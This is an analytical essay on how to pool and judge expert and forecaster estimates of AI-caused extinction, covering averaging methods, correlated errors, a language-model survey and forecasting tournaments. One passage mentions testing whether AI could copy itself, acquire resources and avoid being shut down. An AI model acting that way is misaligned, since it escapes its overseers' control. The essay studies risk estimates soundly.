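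But suppose the calm expert had recognised the species from a feature that the other had overlooked. Then "one in a million" would reflect strong evidence, and taking the mean would discard nearly all of it. The geometric mean of odds gives such answers more weight. It also handles new evidence consistently, so if all five experts learn something that doubles their odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds double too. With the mean, averaging the five revised answers gives 24 percent, but doubling the odds of the old average gives 29 percent. The geometric mean of odds outperformed both the mean and the median in two large comparisons on questions whose outcomes later became known, but these were mostly ordinary forecasting questions answered by regular forecasters.

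The geometric mean of odds can't be applied directly to the AI Impacts data. A single answer of 0 percent pulls the result to 0 and a single answer of 100 percent pulls it to 100. The data contain both, so the pooled figure is undefined until someone chooses values to replace them. AI Impacts suspects that many of the answers of 0 and 1 percent would be better represented by tiny fractions of a percent, and notes that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean, but it can change the geometric mean of odds a great deal. If one respondent in twenty answered 0, treating those answers as one in a billion instead of one in a thousand would halve the pooled odds, and nothing in the survey favours either value.

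The mean, by contrast, is sensitive to a few extreme answers. The most worried 5 percent of respondents, about 66 people, all answered 70 percent or more, so they contribute at least 3.5 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points. Whether they should have that much influence depends on their reasons, which readers can't infer from the mean.

Grace and colleagues summarize the answers to different questions in different ways. For the arrival of HLMI, they fit a probability curve to each respondent's answers and average the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the mean probability reaches 50 percent. For extinction, AI Impacts puts forward the median, which is 5 percent. The mean, which would be closer to the method used for dates, is about 16 percent, or three times as high. Emphasizing the median isn't deceptive, since the paper gives both figures and the median makes the headline less alarming.

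For someone who has to act on the answers, the mean seems to be the better average to use. Researchers who disagree about extinction mostly have access to the same published evidence, so they seem to differ more in their overall picture of how advanced AI would behave than in what evidence they have seen. But this argument assumes that every respondent's picture is equally likely to be right, which is hard to believe of people who had barely thought about the subject.

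### When averaging removes error

If a thousand people guess the number of beans in a jar, some guess too high and others too low, so averaging their guesses cancels most of the errors. Grace and colleagues appeal to this effect. They accept that when answers differ so widely, few of them can be close to the truth, but they note that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other fields. AI Impacts likewise says that the disagreement shows individual respondents to be inaccurate on average, but doesn't show "whether as a group their aggregate judgments are good".

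One part of the case for the crowd is a mathematical certainty. For any set of estimates,

(error of the mean)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the estimates.

The variance can't be negative, so by this measure the mean is never worse, on average, than a randomly chosen member of the group. If a perfectly informed judge would say 5 percent in the earlier example, the five experts' typical error (the square root of their average squared error) is 25.7 percentage points, while the mean misses by 12.2. This is a reason not to ignore the survey and trust one eloquent researcher instead. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the mean is close to the right answer or that it beats every expert. Here it is still 12 points too high, and one of the five experts is exactly right.

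Averaging people's opinions improves accuracy less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose everyone in a village sets their watch by the church clock, and each watch is a minute or two fast or slow. The average of a thousand watches will match the church clock almost to the second, but if the clock is ten minutes slow, the average will be about ten minutes slow too.

Statisticians express this with the correlation between errors, written ρ. A correlation of 0.2 means that if one researcher's estimate is too high by one standard deviation, another's will on average be too high by a fifth of a standard deviation. If *n* people's errors each have variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation, then

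variance of the mean = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

With independent errors ρ is 0, and the variance shrinks towards nothing as *n* grows. With any positive correlation it never falls below ρσ², however many people answer. Dividing σ² by the variance of the mean gives the number of independent answers that would be just as accurate. For the 2,778 respondents of 2023 and a correlation of 0.2, that number is

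2,778 / (1 + 2,777 × 0.2) = 2,778 / 556.4 ≈ 5.

The 0.2 is only an illustration. Measuring the true correlation would take a series of similar questions with known answers, and AI catastrophe offers none. Other values give very different results, though the larger ones all make a big survey look small:

| Correlation between errors | 10 respondents are worth | 100 are worth | 2,778 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
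| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from sources whose errors are related, and found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, says that experts' opinions are typically highly dependent and that this is the main difficulty in combining them. He recommends either training experts so that their opinions are more independent or using combination methods that account for the dependence.

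The mean answer to the general question in the 2023 survey has a standard error, calculated in the usual way, of 23 divided by the square root of 1,321, or about 0.6 percentage points. This measures how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion of people like its respondents. If respondents' errors had a correlation of 0.2, the same mean would have a standard error of about 11.5 points as an estimate of the danger itself. (The observed spread of 23 points leaves out any error that all respondents share, so this calculation first scales it up to 25.7.) Grace and colleagues draw a related distinction about their forecasts of dates. They explain that the confidence interval around the 2023 forecast is narrower than the one for 2022 because more people answered, not because the respondents' predictions had converged.

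### What AI researchers have in common

The objection to trusting the crowd's average is that AI researchers are too alike. They have taken similar courses and read many of the same papers, and most have heard the same few arguments about superintelligence, often second-hand. They may share a tendency to overrate their own technology, or a reluctance to believe that their work could end in disaster. Some respondents with no opinion of their own may also have repeated the 5 percent figure that newspapers had reported from earlier rounds. Copying can't fully explain that figure, because the median was already 5 percent in 2016, when there was no earlier round to copy.

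Wide disagreement among respondents shows that they are not all repeating one figure, but it does not prove that they think independently. Their answers could be scattered just as widely around a centre that is far too high or far too low, and no analysis of the answers alone would detect it. If every researcher overestimated the risk by 10 percentage points, the spread would be the same as if nobody did.

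Experts may agree because they are right, as astronomers do when they predict the time of the next eclipse. The formula is about correlated errors, not correlated answers, so critics need a reason to think that researchers share a mistake. There is plenty of reason to suspect one, since the subject is new and emotive, researchers get no feedback, and question wording strongly affects their answers. But critics usually lack a reason to think that the mistake runs in a particular direction. Shared professional optimism would make the survey's figure too low, and shared exposure to alarming arguments would make it too high. Until someone can show which effect is stronger, correlated error is a reason to be less certain of any estimate drawn from the survey, including a reassuring one.

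When experts' errors are correlated, surveying more of the same kind of expert adds little evidence about the risk. If the correlation is 0.2, 100 respondents are equivalent to 4.8 independent answers, and 2,778 respondents are equivalent to 5.0. The larger sample is still useful for describing opinion, comparing subgroups and testing different wordings. A second group with different blind spots would add far more evidence about the risk, although such a group may be hard to find. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between the groups showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance would produce. The groups may agree because they all see the same evidence clearly or because they all follow the same news.

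### One answer from 241 language models

In November 2026 Kauk put the general extinction question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) from 33 developers. Kauk queried each model at every reasoning setting it offered and repeated every query five times, at a total cost of about $35.

| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
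|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0–70% | 3.5–15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

Kauk rejects treating the AI systems' 241 answers as independent judgments, which would give a standard error of 0.3 points and put the risk between 9.6 and 10.8 percent. Of the models' explanations, 18 percent referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers or forecasters, and the question and its published answers may have been in the training data. Developers also shape the opinions a model expresses when they train it to behave acceptably. Kauk concludes that the models plausibly reproduce an average of what people have written, which would explain why their answers differ so little. A person who asks several chatbots may therefore come to believe in a consensus that does not exist among humans.

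When Kauk asked the same model again at the same setting, the answer often changed. Only about 54 percent of the variation in single answers reflected stable differences between models and settings, and the rest was noise. Averaging five answers raised the stable share to 85 percent. Averaging repeated answers therefore gives a much better measurement of what each model tends to answer, but it doesn't remove an error that all the models learned from the same texts.

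Two of the findings don't fit simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0 percent at the cheap end of the price range to 13.2 percent at the expensive end. And models that reasoned for longer hardly changed their best guess but raised the upper limit of the range they considered plausible. Kauk considers whether AI systems may be beginning to understand their own capabilities, in which case the newer ones might have better grounds for their answers. The newer models also agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for those released since early March 2026 and 5.5 for the older ones. But as Kauk notes, newer models may share more of their training data, including published estimates of the risk. Because this could explain the growing agreement, the agreement is no evidence that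 the models are getting closer to the truth.

### A forecast about other forecasters

Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 forecasting tournament, published the first results from a standing panel of more than 300 AI experts. According to the report, the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. However, the institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel's members would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best match for what had happened, so their answers were not probabilities of the scenario itself.

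A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 5 percent chance, and who expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it even if it doesn't. The share this expert should expect is

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.23.

Now take one who gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance but expects the panel to be slow to admit it, with 50 percent choosing "rapid" if it happens and 5 percent if it doesn't:

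0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.23.

Both respondents should answer 23 percent, although one thinks rapid progress is eight times as likely as the other does. We can't work out the average belief from an average of such answers.

The institute asked its question indirectly partly so that it could score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The institute's researchers also said that they trust the panel as a whole more than any single member, and that a stubborn expert's prediction of what colleagues will say can be more useful than the expert's own view. These are sensible reasons to ask the question, but they don't justify reporting the answers as probabilities of rapid progress.

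Two critics raised the error on an effective altruism forum, and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now gives 23 percent as the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid". The institute maintained that the error had no large effect on its main findings, which is fair, since it affected one question out of 18. The results for that question are harder to correct, because at least one respondent admitted misreading it. If others also gave their own probability of rapid progress, the 23 percent is an average of answers to two different questions.

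AI Impacts avoids this problem by asking respondents for their own probability of extinction or disempowerment, but no one can score those answers.

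## Whether anyone has shown skill at estimating this risk

After a few hundred forecasts, anyone can check a weather forecaster's skill by seeing whether it rained on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way, so researchers have looked for indirect signs of skill, such as a good record on other questions or the ability to persuade well-informed opponents.

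### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt is the forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular dangers, including AI. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and the institute gave prizes for persuasive written reasons.

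Rewarding accuracy was harder because the institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners. For questions about dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more the better they predict other participants' answers. The idea is that people who cannot coordinate will do best by working out the true answer and expecting others to do the same.

The median answers on AI were:

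| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human population falls below 5,000, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The typical AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, eight times the typical superforecaster's estimate. The expert figure comes from only 29 people, compared with 88 superforecasters. The superforecasters considered AI important despite their low estimates. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

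Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of embarrassment, as with forecasts that no one will check for decades. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

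That pattern could also have an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks the danger begins with superintelligence, and that superintelligence is decades away, should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. But Karger and colleagues also found that the most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else would be, which is harder to explain away. It suggests that these participants had mostly been talking to people who agreed with them.

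One result from reciprocal scoring seems to favour the low estimates. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, and 0.24 percent among the best fifth of AI experts, which was only five people. Hadshar also reports that superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with superforecasters rather than knowledge of AI.

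### Eight weeks of disagreement

Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for danger. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller group of 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants. It found the concerned participants mainly through Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism community. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants in both groups read background material, debated online, and met in pairs on video calls to summarize each other's views.

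At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant gave 25 percent. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

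The sceptics and the concerned group could each state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement. They started from different assumptions about what is normal. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that everyone would die only if many separate things went wrong. The concerned group thought that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, and that humanity's survival would require many separate things to go right.

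Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would narrow the disagreement between the two groups. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group gave this a 25 percent chance and the sceptics 1 percent. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5 percent.

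Part of this result is arithmetic. People cannot consistently expect evidence to move them far from their current beliefs. A sceptic at 0.1 percent can give at most a 10 percent chance to ever reaching 1 percent, since a higher chance would already imply a higher estimate today. Measuring the gap in percentage points also hides large changes of mind among sceptics. If METR found those abilities, the median sceptic would go from 0.1 to 1 percent and the median concerned participant would stay at 25 percent. The gap would shrink only from 24.9 to 24 points, but the ratio between the two estimates would fall from 250 to 25.

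The two groups had different ideas of who the experts are, and each would change its estimates most if people like themselves changed their minds. The sceptics would raise their estimates if superforecasters became worried. The concerned group would lower theirs sharply if leading researchers on AI alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) became less worried, but the median sceptic would not change their estimate in response.

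### Which group counts as expert

A third kind of expert gave much higher estimates in February 2026, when the organizers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 answers that attendees allowed the organizers to publish had a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The lowest was 5 percent, more than ten times the superforecasters' median.

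The two figures are estimates for different events. The safety leaders' question covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, and it counted permanent disempowerment as well as death. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10 percent, and others did not think disempowerment would necessarily be bad. The safety leaders are clearly far more worried, but dividing 25 by 0.38 does not show that they are 66 times as worried.

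The safety leaders can claim to have studied the question for longer than anyone else, but people seldom spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible. A researcher who looks into AI risk and decides that it is tiny will probably find other work, and so will not be at the meeting. A poll of theologians about whether God exists has the same problem. Most theologians believe in God, and many of them believed before they studied theology, so the poll would be poor evidence even if they are right.

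Superforecasters also went through a selection process, but it had nothing to do with AI. They earned the title mostly on questions about politics and economics that closed within a year or two, a period in which usually nothing dramatic happens. Expecting little change helps on such questions, but it might be a handicap on a question about an unprecedented technology over 78 years. We can't tell from their record whether it is.

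The AI experts in the tournament and the thousands of researchers in the AI Impacts survey know more than most superforecasters about how AI systems work, but they have no measured record of forecasting catastrophes. We currently have no good way to say which group is the real expert, because each has a relevant qualification and no one has tested any of them on a similar problem. Rosenberg and colleagues say of forecasting technological change over such long periods, "There is no evidence that anyone can do this well."

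### No reference class and no theory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest argument that evidence of skill at estimating this risk cannot exist for now. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that people may assign probabilities to unique events but deny that anyone has a justification for the numbers in circulation. They argue that a forecaster can convince a doubter only by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking for trust in the forecaster's own judgment.

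Induction needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is. A car insurer uses accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent. The choice is less clear for political events. One could compare a possible Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

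The 2023 follow-up supports them. The concerned group used species that met a more intelligent one as its reference class, while the sceptics used the usual pace of change. Neither choice is silly, and they lead to estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Some estimates are still more reasonable than others without a good reference class, but the argument has to be about which comparison fits, and the frequency within each comparison does little to resolve it.

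A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns are how technology will progress and how people will govern it. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this is shaky and can't be used to estimate whether humans would keep control.

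The nearest thing to a theory is a chain of premises. Hadshar cites one by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who gave a 65 percent chance that it will become feasible by 2070 to build powerful AI that plans and acts strategically, 80 percent that there will be strong incentives to build it, 40 percent that it will be much harder to build safe versions than tempting unsafe ones, and 65 percent that some of the unsafe ones will seek power in very damaging ways. Each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold, so one can multiply them:

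0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14.

Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities to reach an overall estimate of 5 percent for an existential catastrophe. Separating the premises is useful because a critic can reject one and see how the estimate changes. But only the multiplication is deductive. The four probabilities are personal judgments, so the result is no better founded than they are.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that subjective probabilities without cases or a theory behind them are "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. To Narayanan and Kapoor, the participants' written reasons seemed like speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent machines. One was that AI might cool the planet because computers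 run faster in the cold, and another was that it might leave for space and ignore us.

This is a persuasive case against the precision of the estimates, but a weaker one against their direction, because speculation varies in quality and a reader can judge the reasons for an estimate without trusting the number.

### Why a good record might not help

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate may still point to past success. Narayanan and Kapoor see three obstacles to this. The simplest is that nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today. Reciprocal scoring avoids this obstacle but not the other two. One of those is that skill in forecasting one subject may not carry over to another. Few people would prepare for aliens to land within a year just because someone with an excellent record on elections predicted it.

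Extinction is a tail risk, meaning a very unlikely event with very large consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor make a mathematical argument that nobody can tell from an ordinary track record whether a forecaster exaggerates such risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G's forecast for an event with a one-in-a-million chance is 10,000 times too high.

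Judges can score forecasts in several ways. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. F will do better than G on average under both rules, but only slightly, because the two disagree about just 1 percent of the events and by less than one percentage point even there. With G's minimum written as ε, F's average lead per event is about

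ε² / 4 = 0.000025 under the logarithmic score, and

ε³ / 3 = 0.00000033 under the Brier score.

A lead this small is hard to distinguish from luck. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead. These rough figures keep only the powers of ε. A fuller calculation gives about two billion and two trillion, which would strengthen their point.

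However, they assume that F and G forecast different events. Most of the luck then comes from one of them happening to get easier questions or kinder outcomes. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical on 99 percent of them, and the luck cancels out. What is left is the difference on the events below 1 percent, and that is much less noisy:

| Events that F and G forecast | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
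|---|---|---|
| Different events | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| The same events | roughly 100,000 | roughly 100,000 |
| The same events, all with true probabilities below 1% | roughly 1,000 | roughly 1,000 |

For the Brier score, using shared rather than different events divides the number of questions needed by about 20 million. Forecasting tournaments normally give everyone the same questions, so the shared-events rows are the relevant ones. Still, 100,000 questions is far more than any person has answered, and the 2022 tournament had only 172. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that G's exaggeration would go unnoticed on an ordinary mixture of questions.

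But they go further and call such exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable", which is too strong. An examiner who suspects exaggeration can choose to ask about rare events alone. Suppose G gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If G's forecasts were right, the chance that none happened would be only about 5 percent, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. So a few hundred questions about rare events would be enough to expose a very large exaggeration.

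Suitable questions exist, for example about particular volcanoes or one-day market crashes. People's answers would show who exaggerates the risk of eruptions and crashes, but not whether the same people exaggerate the risk from superintelligence. The argument about tail risks therefore depends on the earlier argument about whether skill carries over from one subject to another, and the trillion forecasts add little to that earlier argument.

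Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0 percent to something that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an unsure forecaster will rationally choose the high end of the plausible range.

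They correct this in a footnote. The logarithmic scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting the mean of the range. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million should report about 0.5 percent. That is half the top figure and about 5,000 times the bottom one, but it isn't an exaggeration, because those beliefs imply an overall probability of about 0.5 percent. The logarithmic rule also can't explain the tournament's figures for 2100, which came from reciprocal scoring.

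The points about selection are better, but they cover only why forecasters might overestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate it, and set them aside because people are using high estimates, not low ones, to argue for restrictions. That may be fair in a policy debate, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether 3 percent is too high or too low.

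### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament and then moved to the forecasting platform Metaculus, answered within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that probabilities help people say what they mean and reason about events without a clear reference class, and that they let others hold forecasters to account.

The first claim is the strongest, and one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she saw only a 15 percent chance of doom. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show that people understand the same number in wildly different ways, but the word "optimist" alone would have misled her listeners, who could tell what she meant from the number.

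In Hickman's own example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10 percent. Both would worry more if AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1 percent chance and would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80 percent chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2 percent. Hickman means the example to show why the first person would react so much more strongly.

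The second person's numbers are consistent, but the first person's are impossible. A 1 percent chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk that the person started with. Starting from one in a million, they could go no higher than one in ten thousand after the attack. This slip helps Hickman's case in one way, because nobody could have found it if the example had said "very unlikely" and "more worried". It also shows how hard such small numbers are to handle, even for someone who works with forecasts for a living. The college graduates whose median fell by a factor of 600,000 when the answer format changed had the same difficulty on a larger scale.

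Hickman's main example of reasoning without a clear reference class is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, when articles were still explaining why it would not happen, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34 percent chance of an invasion before 2023. Their estimate was 45 percent by 28 January and jumped to 70 percent on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters did well, but wars between neighbours have happened many times, new evidence arrived every week, and the question closed within about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted forecasting of that kind. The example shows that forecasters can combine evidence when there is plenty of it, but there isn't plenty of evidence about superintelligence.

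Hickman's claim about accountability is the one that could make estimates of extinction useful, because it offers a way to choose between them. She suggests that if someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI advances, we should trust them less when they call it hype. This requires people who are good at forecasting AI in the short run to roughly agree about the long run, and the institute has since been able to check whether they do.

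By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Participants' short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, for every kind of risk. The most accurate quarter were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

The test that Hickman proposed has so far given no reason to prefer one group's estimate over the other's. This result isn't decisive, because many of the 38 questions were about energy, weapons and other matters that have little to do with AI, and her suggestion concerned AI in particular. Accuracy scores also varied little between groups, which makes any correlation with them hard to detect. More questions will close in 2030. For now, no one can defend either 0.38 or 3 percent by citing the record of those who gave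 it.

On the tournament questions that have closed, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that if we trust any of the tournament's numbers, it should be the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in past research.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

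Participants in the tournament forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Participants also underestimated how language models would score on three standard tests. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

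An earlier group of forecasters had made the same mistake. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), they predicted scores on two of the same benchmarks, and the actual scores fell at the far upper edge of what they had thought possible.

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey were further off. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050, 27 years away. In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis from December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

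Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress, as they did in the tournament with green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about the climate. Their better result on AI may therefore reflect a general optimism about technology as much as an understanding of machine learning.

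The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple predictions, that nothing would change and that the current trend would continue. On average, individual forecasters did not beat either one. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the prediction of no change, but it did not beat the prediction that the trend would continue. The participants therefore showed modest skill, even on questions with good data and deadlines two or three years away.

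Some people who expected rapid progress did well over a shorter period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
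|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

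These forecasters were close on three of the five benchmarks and too cautious on the other two. They did worse on events outside the laboratory, underestimating revenue by almost half and overestimating public concern threefold. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did.

Within the group, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so this is not clearly a success for people who fear catastrophe. The forecasts looked only a year ahead and were most accurate where forecasters could extend an existing trend. Forecasting catastrophe requires predicting how companies, governments and the public will respond to AI, which is closer to predicting revenue and public concern than to predicting a mathematics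 score.

Forecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what its standing panel thought in April and May 2026. The panel forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over the previous nine months, the experts' average forecast had risen from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' had risen about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

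The superforecasters now expect some milestones earlier than the experts do, whereas in 2022 they expected them later. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that beats nearly all professionals at non-physical work for a comparable price. The median superforecaster predicted it for 2047 and the median expert for 2050, assuming it comes before 2100, which both groups gave an 80 percent chance. The dates refer to the year when most of the panel would agree that it had come.

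Even the revised forecasts may have underestimated how fast AI would improve. The institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. In November METR found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace also held for tasks completed with 80 percent reliability, models would have passed eight hours in about October 2026.

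### From capability to catastrophe

That forecasters underestimated AI progress so badly does not necessarily mean they also underestimated the risk of extinction. Surprising progress raises one part of the risk estimate, P(H), the chance that very capable AI exists by a given date. It may not raise the other part, P(C | H), the chance of catastrophe if such AI exists, which depends on whether people can control it.

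After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Hadshar gives the medians of those who answered:

| Probability that AI causes human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if general AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if general AI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

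A superforecaster who became certain of general AI by 2070 would therefore raise their estimate from 0.225 to 1 percent, which is still below the experts' original estimate. The experts would raise their estimates too, so the ratio between the groups would fall only from about nine to six. Most of their disagreement was about what happens once general AI exists.

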